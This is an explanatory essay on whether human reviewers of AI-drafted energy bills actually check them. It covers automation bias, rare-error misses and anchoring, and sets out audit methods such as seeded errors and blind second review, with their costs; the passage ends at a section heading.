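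Some suppliers may try to save hours by having people check only some of the bills. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested AI tools on six kinds of financial document work. People had to check all of a tool's output when it gave no indication of its confidence, but when it cited sources and stated its confidence, they could check about 49% and still keep remaining errors within 1% in 17 of 20 set-ups. If the same share held for bills, the supplier would need 41 reviewers, but it would then send about half of its bills without approval, which is exception review.

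### When drafts increase faster than reviewers

Software companies have already run into this shortage. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. These are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts them.

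By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment.

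Reviewers can check a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures do not prove that they stopped looking. When He and colleagues compared similar pull requests by the same author, those written with AI took about 20% longer from first human review to adoption and received slightly more comments. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. That is mildly reassuring, but many defects never lead to a reversal, and the data come from a single company with unusually generous AI budgets.

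The decline in human review may not be the same everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed changes with traces of AI a median of 8 percentage points less often than other changes. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active contributors accounted for much of it.

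The software company could skip human review for a third of its changes. A supplier that has promised approval of every bill can't do that openly, so it is under pressure to spend less time on each one. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that when a company generates decisions much faster than people can verify them, approval becomes a formality.

Naito shows how growth can make the shortage permanent. If review load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity by a fixed amount, load eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity there was at first. If capacity would otherwise stay constant, doubling it delays this by ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where g is the annual growth rate of the load. At 30% growth, the delay is 2.6 years.

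This result is theoretical, and Naito calls the capacity condition an uncalibrated hypothesis. It concerns fields such as patents and court filings, where anyone can submit as much as they like and no machine can check whether the output is correct. Naito excludes caseloads that an institution controls. The number of bills depends on the number of customers, and software can recompute much of a bill from the readings and the tariff, so only the capacity condition applies directly to billing. If the customer base grew by 2% a year, the same formula would give 35 years.

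A supplier's review load is more likely to rise sharply when it gives the AI something new to write. If the supplier added an AI-written explanation to every bill and each took 30 seconds to check, it would need 14 more reviewers from the first month. AI drafts can also be longer than what people write. In the Dutch hospital, replies based on a draft had a median of 54 words, compared with 34 for those written from scratch.

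## Why reviewers come to approve without checking

Even if a supplier hires all 84 reviewers and gives them three minutes for every bill, the reviewers can still rubber-stamp, which means approving bills without a check that could have led to refusal. Conscientious reviewers can drift into this too, because most of the bills they see are correct and approving is easier than refusing.

One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or without looking for any. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides it into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. A bill reviewer makes the first kind of error if she approves a rate of 25p with the customer's 24p contract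 open beside it, and the second if she overlooks a promised credit because the draft doesn't mention it.

The pressures described below make a reviewer less likely to notice errors on the page or to check other records for more. Some also discourage her from refusing a bill even after she has noticed something wrong.

### Errors are rare

At 20 bills an hour and a defect rate of 0.5%, a reviewer sees one defective bill every ten hours of work. If she reviews only routine bills, she sees one about every 16 hours, or nearly three working days. In between, every draft she checks is right, so she has less and less reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

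Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people searching images miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. Observers looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as reported in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and it has proved hard to reduce.

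The overall defect rate may understate the problem, because each kind of error is even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If ten kinds of error each accounted for an equal share of the supplier's defective bills, each kind would affect 0.05% of bills. A reviewer could work for more than two weeks without seeing one particular kind, such as a wrong opening reading.

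Checking a bill differs from searching a picture, so these percentages don't carry over directly. A reviewer who compares a bill's opening reading with the previous bill's closing reading will see a mismatch however rare mismatches are. Rarity affects whether she keeps comparing the readings after they have matched 500 times in a row.

A more accurate AI system can therefore make reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose the defect rate falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, and the detection rate falls from 70% to 30% as reviewers stop expecting errors. The supplier would then send 140 defective bills a month instead of 300. Customers are still better off, but if reviewers had stayed attentive and kept catching 70% of defects, only 60 would have gone out.

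### Fluent drafts look right

People tend to judge text true when it is easy to read, according to research that Naito cites, and language models write fluently whether or not the content is accurate. A clumsy sentence or a missing figure might make a reviewer stop and check, but a polished explanation of a wrong charge gives no such warning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent text makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

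The closest parallel to checking customer letters is an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025). PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises it. In a simulation, 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors, and the doctors missed two-thirds of these on average. Only one doctor dealt with all four. The detection rate was therefore about 33%, close to the 30% that the running example assumes for inattentive reviewers.

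Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Only five of the 20 doctors caught that error.

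At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but only 35–45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, so some must have changed the text and left the error in it. A bill reviewer can do the same by softening the tone of an explanation without checking the reading behind it. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance. The sample was small. All the doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made when writing the replies themselves.

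Trust can also form quickly. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested a system that helps researchers review scientific literature and requires their approval at several points. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 participants rated how far they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. On a five-point scale, 22 (34.9%) chose 4 or 5, while 19 chose 1 or 2. Participants who trusted the unchecked output more also tended to expect larger time savings. The study recorded what people said they would accept and didn't observe whether they checked anything, so it is much weaker evidence than the experiment with doctors.

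In billing, a convincing explanation probably reduces detection most for errors that a reviewer can find only in other records. For example, the draft with the mistyped opening reading might add that the household used more energy than estimated over the winter. The £75 charge would then seem to make sense, and the reviewer might not open the original reading. If she stops opening other records, her detection rate can't exceed 60% under the earlier assumptions, however carefully she reads the page.

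### The draft anchors the reviewer's judgement

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or suggestion one sees. A reviewer who starts from a draft bill for £75 asks whether £75 could be right, and can usually find a reason why it could. If she started from the readings, she would have to work out an amount herself.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues tested how suggestions influenced 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and put each in a standard category. Each mammogram came with a suggestion they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

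| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the mammogram on the screen in front of them. Expertise helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these cases right. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the percentages show how people respond to supposed AI advice and may not match results with a real product. The radiologists also had to choose among several categories, and a suggestion can influence that kind of judgement more easily than it can influence checking a sum. Deciding whether a customer acted unreasonably, and must therefore pay for energy used more than 12 months ago, is more like rating a mammogram than checking a sum.

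### Refusing takes more work than approving

Approving a bill takes one click, but to refuse it the reviewer may have to find the correct figure, write down a reason and pass the case to a colleague. Doctors face the same imbalance when they review AI-drafted replies to patients. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in the drafts can leave doctors with more editing to do.

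In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how having to correct errors affects people's decisions. They showed each of 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that the workers believed an AI system had extracted, and they had to say whether it was correct. Half the workers also had to enter the right value whenever they called a figure wrong. The researchers scored only the last seven tables and had planted errors in four of them.

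Workers who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. That difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object. For a supplier, the additional missed errors and the avoided false alarms don't cancel out if a missed error costs more than a false alarm.

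In the running example, the supplier and the reviewer can have different interests. If a colleague needs 15 minutes to investigate a refused bill, each refusal costs £7.50. An escaped error on a high-risk bill costs £120, so the supplier gains on average from refusing any high-risk bill with more than about a 6% chance of being wrong. A reviewer who has to investigate the bill herself, and will never hear from the customer, may refuse only when she is nearly certain. If she notices 70% of the defective bills but refuses only four in five of those, her detection rate is 56%.

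### Targets reward speed

Managers can easily count the bills each reviewer finishes in an hour. If the target is 20, a reviewer who spends 15 extra minutes on a suspicious bill falls five bills behind. If she approves it without the extra checking, any error may surface weeks later as a complaint to another department, and perhaps nobody will connect it with her. She will therefore tend to skip the slowest checks, the ones that require looking at other records.

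Naito points out that institutions see only the errors their reviewers detect. If reviewers in the running example become inattentive, their manager sees them stop fewer defective bills each month. He may conclude that the AI has improved and raise the target, even though more defective bills are reaching customers.

The evidence is mixed on whether paying people for accuracy makes them more accurate. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was too small or because the workers were already doing their best. In image searches, however, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when some targets earned them more than others. Neither study set a speed target, so the patent examiners described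 earlier, who became more lenient when they had less time, are better evidence of how speed targets affect reviewers.

### Responsibility is spread

Several groups have a chance to catch a wrong tariff before it reaches a customer. One team tests the AI system, another maintains the tariff table, a third writes the rules that hold unusual bills, and a reviewer then approves each bill. The reviewer may assume that someone would have caught a wrong tariff earlier, while the team that maintains the table assumes that she will catch it.

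Adding another reviewer can make this worse. If two reviewers work independently and each stops 70% of the defective bills they see, together they stop 91%. But if each relies on the other and stops only 30%, together they stop 51%, which is less than one attentive reviewer would stop alone. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions an experiment in which searching the same images together did not help two people find more of the rare targets. They may not have been relying on each other, but the result is a reason not to count on the full 91%.

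### Mortgages, insurance claims and heat pumps

People approved documents without checking them long before AI drafted any. Around 2010, American lenders foreclosing on homes through the courts needed sworn statements from employees who were supposed to know the facts of each case. One GMAC Mortgage employee testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month without checking the details himself, a practice that became known as robo-signing. If he spent 120 hours a month signing, he would have had about 43 seconds for each document.

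Many of the borrowers really had fallen behind on their payments, so a signer could go a long time without anyone challenging a statement. The courts treated each signature as evidence that someone had checked the statement. In 2012, five large mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna, an American health insurer, used software to compare the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures the company accepted for it. Where they didn't match, company doctors signed the refusals in batches. According to the report, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, whereas a three-minute check of every claim would have taken 15,000 hours.

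Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system used simple sorting technology rather than AI, covered common, low-cost procedures and helped to pay doctors faster. It also said the review came after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. These points are relevant to how much harm the refusals did, but 1.2 seconds is still too short to read a patient's file. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed.

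A bill reviewer usually approves a charge, whereas Cigna's doctors approved refusals to pay. In both settings, the person who signs can easily accept what the software proposes, and the customer has to complain to have the case properly examined.

The British foundation Nesta saw similar behaviour on a much smaller scale. Its *Showing the practical value of agentic AI for driving impact* describes a prototype, built over four months with its partner Renbee, that handles heat-pump installers' applications to electricity network companies. At certain points, a person had to approve what the AI agent was about to do. In Nesta's *Five questions to ask before building an AI agent*, the developers say that during early feedback, installers were at times happy to click through these steps without reading the details.

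Nesta had presented the tool as a way to get rid of paperwork, so the installers expected it to run by itself. The agent also asked for permission before every action, even trivial ones. Nesta doesn't say how often installers skipped the details, and feedback on a prototype is weak evidence, but the incident illustrates a problem with approving every decision in a bill separately. If each of the supplier's bills contained five decisions, its reviewers would receive a million requests a month, most of them about things like an unchanged address.

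### When reviewers do catch errors

The experiments differ greatly in how many errors people caught.

| Task | How common errors or targets were | Share that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Finding tools in images (Wolfe and colleagues) | 50% of images | 93% |
| | 1% of images | 70% |
| Finding illegal items in a game (Association for Psychological Science) | Each above 1% | 92% |
| | Each below 0.15% | 27% |
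| Checking emissions figures (Beck and colleagues) | 4 of 7 figures | 82% of mistyped values, 77% of values from the wrong year or category, 31% of errors that required applying the rules |
| Rating mammograms with a wrong suggestion (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 12 of 40 suggestions | 20–46%, depending on experience |
| Checking patient messages (PcMED Project) | 4 of 18 drafts | 33% |

The rarity of errors can't fully explain why reviewers miss them. The doctors missed two-thirds of the errors even though more than a fifth of their drafts were wrong. People searching images for tools missed only 30% of them, even when just one image in 100 contained a tool. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the same workers caught most of the errors they could find by comparing two numbers on the screen, but fewer than a third of those that required understanding the rules for counting emissions.

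A reviewer therefore has a good chance of catching an explanation that gives the amount due as £57 when the bill shows £75. She is less likely to catch a back-bill that misapplies the 12-month limit, unless she knows the rule and thinks of it while checking the bill. Errors in the high-risk group are common enough to keep a reviewer alert, since at three minutes a bill she would see two an hour, but many of them will be hard to spot.

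In the same experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures. Workers judged later suggestions the same way whether the first three were all right or all wrong. This is some evidence against the idea that early accuracy makes people trust a system too readily, but three suggestions are far fewer than the thousands of correct bills a reviewer sees.

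Evidence from hospitals also shows that people don't accept every draft they're given. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, clinicians used few of the AI-drafted replies and edited nearly all the ones they used before sending them. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. These clinicians could ignore a draft and write their own reply, which was often just as quick. A bill reviewer has no equally quick alternative, because rejecting a bill creates extra work. Clinicians may also have edited for tone or length, so frequent editing doesn't prove they found the errors.

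A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is approving bills without checking them. Each reviewer receives about 2,400 bills a month, of which 12 are defective on average. An attentive reviewer who never refuses a good bill refuses about eight and approves 99.65%. An inattentive one refuses about four and approves 99.85%, and someone who checks nothing approves 100%. A reviewer who refused one bill in 100 at random would have the lowest approval rate, 99%, but would stop a defective bill only about once every eight months.

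The approval rate is more informative where errors are common. In the high-risk group, an attentive reviewer should refuse about 7% of bills, so the chance of her approving 100 in a row is less than one in a thousand.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish named the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the human takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation. Naito applies the idea to people who review AI output and are responsible for it without having meaningful control over it.

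This criticism fits some forms of bill approval well. Suppose a supplier gives a reviewer 20 seconds for each bill and a screen that shows only the draft. She approves the £75 charge, the customer complains, and the log records her approval. She could not have found the mistyped reading with the time and records she had. The supplier chose both, as well as the AI system and the hourly target, but investigators who start with the log will identify her first. The supplier can then retrain or dismiss her and change nothing else, so the next reviewer will approve the same kind of error.

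There is a good case for keeping a named person responsible for each bill, although some people conclude that the signature is worse than useless because it reassures customers and managers about a check that didn't happen. A customer who disputes a back-bill needs someone who can explain the decision and has the authority to reverse it, and software can't be held to account for either. A name in the record also lets the supplier ask the reviewer what they saw. Using a second AI system to check the bills wouldn't solve the problem of unchecked approval because, as Naito argues, a person who approves a bill by relying on an unverified checker certifies something that nobody has reviewed.

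Both arguments can be right, because they concern different duties. It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible for ignoring a contract that was open on her screen. The manager who decides how many bills she must clear in an hour and which records she can open should answer for the errors that those decisions made impossible to catch, including the £75 charge.

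## How to tell whether approvals are real checks, and how to keep them so

An approval log looks much the same whether or not anyone checked the bills, so the supplier has to test the reviewers' work to find out whether they are checking.

### What auditors look for behind a signature

Financial auditors have long had this problem, because companies rely on managers to review and sign off figures. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American public companies, warned them in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that a sign-off alone is little or no evidence that a review works. Auditors have to check whether the review could catch a significant error if done as intended, and whether the manager actually does it that way.

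In the alert's example, the auditor picks some past reviews, obtains the information the manager used and repeats her analysis. He then compares the discrepancies he finds with those the manager investigated, and checks how she resolved them. A supplier could test approved bills the same way. The tester would check each selected bill against the contract, the meter data and the earlier bills, and see whether the reviewer had caught the same errors.

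The PCAOB also tells auditors not to conclude that a control works just because they found no errors in the accounts. If March's bills happen to be right, that doesn't show the supplier whether its reviewers would catch a wrong one. When a review relies on computer-generated reports, auditors have to test those reports too. A supplier would likewise have to test the account record, which may contain a mistyped reading. People are less objective in testing a control when they report to whoever runs it, so the manager who sets the hourly target is a poor choice of tester.

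Auditors themselves often fail to check controls properly. In inspections for 2010, PCAOB staff found that audit firms lacked enough evidence for their opinion on a company's controls in 46 of 309 audits. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) still lists audit teams that did not evaluate the specific steps a reviewer had taken, and a team that ignored how incomplete information affected the reviewer's ability to catch errors. This guidance covers financial reporting, not household bills, but the same reasoning applies to them.

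### Time per bill and refusal rate

The billing system can record how long each bill stays open, so time per item costs almost nothing to collect. A time of two seconds proves that the reviewer didn't check the bill, because nobody can compare it with a contract and a meter record that quickly. But a longer time doesn't prove that she did, because she may have left the bill open while she answered the phone. If her manager sets a minimum time, she will soon learn to leave bills open until it has passed.

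Average review times can also mislead. If a reviewer approves half her bills in 20 seconds and spends 5 minutes 40 seconds on each of the others, her average is three minutes. The full spread of times is more useful, as is a log of which records she opened, although she may open a contract without reading it.

The refusal rate is just as cheap but harder to interpret, because it combines the quality of the drafts with the quality of the checking:

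refusal rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Here f is the share of good bills that the reviewer refuses. A rising refusal rate can mean worse drafts, better checking or more false alarms. Chance also strongly affects each reviewer's figures. An attentive reviewer stops about eight defective bills a month on average, but in about 8% of months she will stop four or fewer. In a team of 84 attentive reviewers, about seven would therefore look inattentive in a typical month.

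The refusal rate is much more informative once someone has counted the defects independently. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports such a count for debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond, so often nobody but the court checks the claim. In a random sample of more than 90 requests, the court had refused none on the requirements studied, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. If staff caught 70% of such defects, the chance of missing all six would be less than one in a thousand.

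### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known defect that the supplier places in the review queue to measure the detection rate. The supplier copies some real bills, puts one defect in each copy and mixes the copies in with the day's work. Reviewers decide as usual. Software outside the approval step then removes every seeded bill, whatever the reviewer decided, so that none reaches a customer.

Suppose the supplier seeds 200 errors in a month and the reviewers stop 120. The estimated detection rate is 60%, and its 95% interval is

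60% ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 60% ± 6.8 percentage points

or about 53% to 67%. With 20 seeds and 12 stopped, the interval would run from about 39% to 81%, which is too wide to distinguish good checking from poor. The supplier needs four times as many seeds to halve the width. Two hundred are enough to judge the team, but each of the 84 reviewers sees only two or three of them, so they say very little about individuals.

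The interval allows only for chance. It doesn't allow for seeds that are easier to find than real errors. Suppose 160 of the 200 were visible on the page and reviewers stopped 112 of those (70%), while the other 40 required another record and reviewers stopped only 8 (20%). If 60% of real defects are visible, as assumed earlier, the detection rate for real defects is

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%

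which is below the bottom of the interval. Past complaints and corrections are a better source of seeds than invented typing mistakes, but they leave out errors that no customer ever noticed. Reviewers may also learn to recognise seeded bills, or take more care in a week when they know a test is running.

If each seed takes 15 minutes to prepare and 3 to review, 200 of them cost £1,800 a month, less than 1% of the £300,000 spent on reviewing. Seeding also makes errors more common, which might keep reviewers more alert. The supplier would need about 1,000 seeds a month, costing £9,000, to raise the share of defective bills in the queue from 0.5% to 1%. That may not help much, since people in the image-search experiment still missed many targets when 1% of images contained one.

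### A blind second review

The supplier can also have a second person check some of the approved bills. This review is blind if she doesn't know what the first reviewer decided, which the supplier can ensure, for example, by mixing approved bills with unreviewed ones. The second check finds real defects, including kinds that nobody thought to seed. The supplier can use a random sample to judge the bill run itself, but here it uses one to test the reviewers.

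Its weakness is that most approved bills are correct even when the checking is poor. Of 1,000 approved bills from the whole run, between one and two would be defective with attentive reviewers and three or four with inattentive ones, too small a difference to tell the two teams apart. The difference is easier to see in high-risk bills. Among 500 approved high-risk bills, the supplier could expect about 16 defects with attentive reviewers and 36 with inattentive ones. A second reviewer who catches 70% of defects would find about 11 in the first case and 25 in the second. Rechecking the 500 bills at £1.50 each costs £750.

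The second reviewer can be wrong too. Worledge and colleagues had three trained law students independently assess each of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, and used the majority view. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount and 32% needed an amended filing. Before the majority vote, agreement between the students ranged from 88% to 100%, depending on the requirement. The majority view was more reliable, but the students spent an average of 14 minutes on a case, while the court's attorneys had about four.

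### Estimating the errors that both reviewers miss

Two reviewers' results can also be used to estimate how many errors neither of them found. Both have to check the same bills independently, including any that the other refused. If the first finds n₁ defects, the second finds n₂ and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two reviewers check the same 500 high-risk bills. One finds 30 defects, the other finds 25, and 15 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 30 defects, so her detection rate seems to be about 50%. If the 25 she found are half of all the defects, the bills contain 50 in total. Together the two reviewers found 40, which leaves an estimated 10 that both missed.

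This works only if a reviewer is no more likely to find a defect the other has found than one the other has missed. In practice both tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones. Suppose the same bills contain another 20 defects caused by mistyped opening readings, which both reviewers miss because they trust the account record. Neither list changes, so the estimate stays at 50 when the true number is 70. The reviewers have missed 30 defects, three times the estimated 10.

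Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum. If the reviewers specialise, say one in tariffs and the other in readings, their lists will overlap too little and the estimate may be too high. Small overlaps also make the estimate unstable. With 12 shared defects instead of 15, it would be about 63.

### What the remedies cost

If the detection rate is low, the supplier can change how reviewers work. Several possible changes add time to every bill. The times in this table are assumptions, and the last column divides the cost for high-risk bills by £120, the cost of an escaped error in that group.

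| Remedy | Extra time per bill | Monthly cost, all 200,000 bills | Monthly cost, 4,000 high-risk bills | Extra high-risk errors it must stop to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the whole bill before seeing the draft | 15 minutes | £1,500,000 | £30,000 | 250 |
| Write down one key figure before seeing the draft | 30 seconds | £50,000 | £1,000 | 9 |
| Give a factual reason for agreeing | 15 seconds | £25,000 | £500 | 5 |
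| Limit each reviewer to 100 bills a day instead of 120 | 36 seconds | £60,000 | £1,200 | 10 |

None of these can pay for itself on routine bills, because even the cheapest would cost £24,500 a month, while all 600 routine defects together cost £12,000.

### Judging before seeing the draft

A reviewer who hasn't seen the AI's draft can't be anchored by it. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for evaluating documents such as grant proposals and research papers, in which reviewers must complete their own assessment before they see the AI's. The tool then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences. For each criterion, the AI gives a justification, excerpts from the document and links to the relevant policy or guideline. Reviewers can mark faulty reasoning, and the tool logs their comments and uses them to improve later evaluations.

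The main evidence for having the reviewer answer before seeing the AI's answer is the research on anchoring, such as the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool by simulating the review of one research paper and did not measure whether reviewers caught more of the AI's mistakes. A tired reviewer can still enter a careless answer just to unlock the AI's, or abandon a correct answer as soon as she sees that the AI disagrees. The supplier can detect the second problem by recording her first answer and how often she changes it.

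The main objection is cost, because a reviewer who prepares her own version first loses the time that AI drafting was meant to save. The full version would have to stop another 250 high-risk errors a month to cover its cost, but attentive reviewers miss only 120. It could still make sense for a smaller group, such as back-bills that depend on the customer's conduct. If 30% of those drafts were wrong and each missed error cost £250, raising the detection rate by 10 percentage points would just cover the extra £7.50 a bill.

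Writing down a single figure takes much less work. A reviewer who sees the customer's photograph of the meter and types in the reading before the draft appears will notice that 4,520 doesn't match 4,250.

### Source records beside each amount

The supplier can also show the evidence next to each figure, with the photograph beside the opening reading and the contract page beside the rate. This costs money to build but may then save time, because reviewers search less. It should also help them catch errors that aren't visible on the bill alone.

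Worledge and colleagues tested something similar. Their "Default Assistant" uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to check whether a debt case meets the legal requirements for a default judgment. For each point, the software retrieves the relevant pages and the model picks out quotations and tables. The software then looks for these in the original documents and discards any it can't find. After this check, the model writes a recommendation with links to the highlighted evidence, and a person makes the decision.

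The experiment involved 66 law students, who received 80 minutes of training and were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. Each student had up to 10 minutes per case to decide whether each of 12 cases met seven requirements. Students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly on average, compared with 88% for those without it. They also took about 13 seconds (26%) less on each requirement.

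Higher accuracy can mean that reviewers catch more defects or that they raise fewer false alarms, and the study reports both.

| Type of defect | Reviews of defective cases | Defects caught without assistant | Defects caught with assistant | Sound cases accepted without assistant | Sound cases accepted with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% |
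| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| Needs an amended filing | 44 | 86% | 89% | 69% | 82% |

In the most serious group, the improvement was from eight defects caught to nine. The increase from 61% to 94% is the most relevant to billing, because it concerns requests for more money than the original complaint asked for. But Worledge and colleagues caution that there were few defects and that some of these differences are only one or two cases. There is firmer evidence that the assistant made review faster and reduced mistakes overall, though much of that reduction came from fewer wrong refusals. A supplier would value this less than catching more errors, since a missed error on a high-risk bill costs far more than a false alarm.

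The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the source records, because no group received recommendations without them. But Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on wrong AI advice, while evidence that let them verify the advice could reduce that reliance. For the £75 bill, this is a reason to show the approver the customer's original photograph of the meter rather than another paragraph about winter heating.

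Conditions in the experiment were better than in many workplaces. The students had more than twice as long as court staff and worked from an explicit checklist. They also used the assistant in only one session, so the results don't show whether they would rely on it more after several months. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court. When a student's time ran out, the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied. A well-designed billing system should instead keep an unfinished bill on hold.

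If the same time saving held for bills, each review would take about 2 minutes 13 seconds instead of three minutes, and the supplier could manage with 62 reviewers instead of 84. If the supplier kept allowing three minutes per bill instead of raising the hourly target, reviewers would have time to look up things that the software didn't show them.

### Reasons for agreeing, workload limits and rotation

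Refusing a bill takes more work than approving it, so one remedy is to make approval take some work too. Beck and colleagues' findings on compulsory corrections support this indirectly. The risk is that reviewers paste "figures checked" into every box. A factual question, such as "What unit rate does the contract give?", is harder to answer without looking. The system can check the answer against the contract, and the supplier also gets a record of what the reviewer looked at. Refusing a bill should also be made easier, for example by letting the reviewer mark the doubtful line and pass the bill on without finding the correct figure herself.

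The evidence for workload limits is somewhat better, and includes the research on patent examiners. In the default-judgment study, even the students without the assistant caught 73% of the defects that should have prevented judgment, while the court had caught none in its sample. Time alone can't explain that difference, since the students also had the checklist and may have been more willing to reject cases. A limit doesn't help if the reviewer still doesn't open the contract. It works best with seeded errors that she can find only by checking other records, because these show whether she uses the extra time.

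Rotation means moving reviewers between types of bill or between pairs of colleagues. A newcomer may question a charge that everyone else has stopped noticing, and changing pairs makes it harder for two people to come to rely on each other. Reviewers of routine bills would also see errors more often during a spell on high-risk bills. But at three minutes each, the high-risk bills take only 200 hours a month to review. Shared among 84 people, that is less than two and a half hours each, which is little practice in applying the back-billing rules. Errors that depend on such rules are already among the hardest to catch, so frequent rotation could lower the detection rate where errors cost the most. Rotation also requires training, and giving all 84 reviewers the 80 minutes that the law students received would cost about £3,400.

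The supplier could instead rotate a smaller group through the high-risk bills and keep some experienced reviewers on those bills permanently. It should measure whether rotation raises the detection rate before making the practice permanent.

### Pointing to the doubtful line

Automated checks can highlight the part of a bill most likely to be wrong, such as an opening reading that differs from the last closing one. The reviewer still approves the whole bill, but she knows where to start. The Default Assistant similarly marked requirements for which it found too little evidence. Students who used it were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without the assistant had judged correctly.

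That is the danger with highlighting, because a reviewer may treat every line without a mark as already checked. Suppose automated checks mark the error in 60% of defective bills and reviewers stop 90% of those. If they become careless about the rest and stop only 30%, the overall detection rate is

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%

This is a large improvement for a team that previously stopped 30% of defective bills, but a slight decline for one that stopped 70%, whose customers now receive 340 defective bills a month instead of 300. The supplier can find out which has happened by seeding errors that the automated checks don't mark and measuring the detection rate for those separately.

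## How review by sampling works

Sampling review tests the bills, unlike seeded errors and blind second reviews, which test the people who check them. In the example used here, about 600 of the 196,000 routine bills are defective in a normal month.

### Judging a run by part of it

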